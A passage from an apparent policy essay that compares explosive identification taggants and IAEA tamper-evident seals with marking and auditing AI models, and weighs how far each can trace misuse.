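Explosives offer a precedent for marking a dangerous product so that investigators can trace its misuse. An identification taggant is a tiny particle that manufacturers mix into an explosive. The best-known kind is a plastic chip with coloured layers. Enough chips survive the blast for a laboratory to read the order of the colours, which identifies the manufacturer and the period of manufacture.

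Switzerland has required taggants in blasting explosives since 1980. The current explosives ordinance, the Swiss Federal Council's *SprstV* (2000), still requires a marking substance that reveals an explosive's origin and production period after it has gone off. In a 1998 progress report, the ATF, the American agency that regulates explosives, gave these figures for bomb attacks in Switzerland between 1984 and 1994:

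| Explosive | Attacks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| Untagged | 191 | 31 | 16% |

The police solved tagged cases nearly three times as often as untagged ones, but Swiss officials told the ATF that taggants were not necessarily the reason. Tagged explosives come from a supply chain with licensed buyers, locked stores and sales records, which give the police other leads. A homemade bomb may leave no such leads. By 1996 taggants had served as evidence in about 15 prosecutions. The officials said the taggants never directly identified the culprit, since a manufacturer may use one code for six months and sell explosives with that code to as many as 300 distributors and users.

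The officials also believed that the law as a whole, including its rules on storage and training, strongly deterred theft and criminal use. The National Research Council, in *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), reports that bombings in Switzerland and nearby countries had declined, but that people attributed this to political changes and only partly to the licensing, storage and tagging programmes. The council's committee thought it reasonable to suppose that well-publicised taggants would make some bombers more reluctant, but was "unaware of any evidence to support this belief".

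Bombers also had plenty of untagged material. For 1989 to 1994, the National Research Council reported 21 uses of untagged dynamite, ten of tagged dynamite and 61 of untagged black powder, which people can buy for sport shooting. Without similar figures from before 1980, nobody can tell whether bombers chose untagged materials to avoid the taggants. Foreign terrorist groups had used explosives made in the countries that sponsored them, and the Swiss conceded that taggants could not have stopped this.

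The United States considered taggants twice without requiring them. In the late 1970s, manufacturers sold more than six million pounds of tagged explosives in a trial. In May 1979 a bomb in a truck killed Robert Riffe, and the taggants led detectives to a dealer in West Virginia, according to The Spokesman-Review. A court convicted James McFillin, though experts were still debating in 1998 how much the taggants had contributed.

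In *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, explained that a taggant would give investigators a list of the last legal purchasers. According to a later summary by the National Research Council, the agency expected taggants to be very useful against certain bombers but of questionable use against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals. Congress cut the funding in 1980. In 1998 the council advised against requiring taggants at that time, mainly because of their cost, which would have raised the price of a common blasting agent by 60 to 109 per cent. The council noted that bombers rarely used commercial high explosives as the main charge, but suggested tagging these first if the threat grew.

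A taggant, like a model fingerprint or watermark, identifies the product but not the person who used it, and offenders can avoid it by finding an unmarked supply. It also adds little when investigators already know who is responsible. British officials told the National Research Council that they had little reason to tag fertiliser, because they knew the Irish Republican Army was behind the bombings and could get fertiliser from many sympathetic farmers. Marking a model likewise adds little against state hackers whom investigators already recognise by their methods.

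Private misuse of a model is harder to deter than a bombing because it may never come to anyone's attention, while a bombing almost always does. Explosives are also used up. A bomber who removed the identifying taggants from a stick of dynamite would have one untagged stick, but someone who removes the mark from a model can give unmarked copies to everyone. Even with these advantages, Swiss police left more than half of the cases involving tagged explosives unsolved.

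### Seals on nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors' seals are a closer comparison for private model use than the paper strip on a pill jar, because the seals are meant to reveal tampering by the people who hold the protected material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. With one common type of seal, an inspector threads a wire through the closure of a container and joins the ends inside a metal cap. The agency has already photographed the unique pattern of scratches inside the cap. On a later visit an inspector replaces the seal, and the agency compares the old cap with the photograph. If the pattern matches and the wire is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again.

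Anyone with wire cutters can break an IAEA seal, but it works because the country has signed an agreement that lets inspectors return. How soon they need to return depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA's traditional goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium within one month if the plutonium is fresh, or three months if it is in spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, the goal is one year.

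Regular inspections make up for a low chance of detection on each occasion. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of checking a particular seal each month. The chance that a broken seal goes unchecked for a year is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, so the chance of discovery within the year is about 93 per cent. On a private machine, the monthly chance of a check is close to zero, so the chance of discovery hardly rises even over a longer period.

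The inspection system meets four of the five conditions almost automatically. Inspectors see the container, the seal shows whether someone opened it, the operator is known, and the agreement sets the rule. Only the penalty is uncertain. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew at once and referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, but the council adopted no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

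A home user has made no such agreement, and no agency has a list of the people to visit. Copying is an even bigger obstacle. An inspector who finds a kilogram of plutonium in its container knows that nobody is using it elsewhere, but a user could show an inspector an untouched copy of a model, with a valid signature, and keep a stripped copy on another drive.

A developer's contract with a company that hosts its model could give the developer the right to inspect it. Auditors could arrive without notice and compare the files on the company's servers with the originals. The company might serve its customers from a different copy, so the auditors would also need to send test questions to the public service and check that its answers match those of the inspected model.
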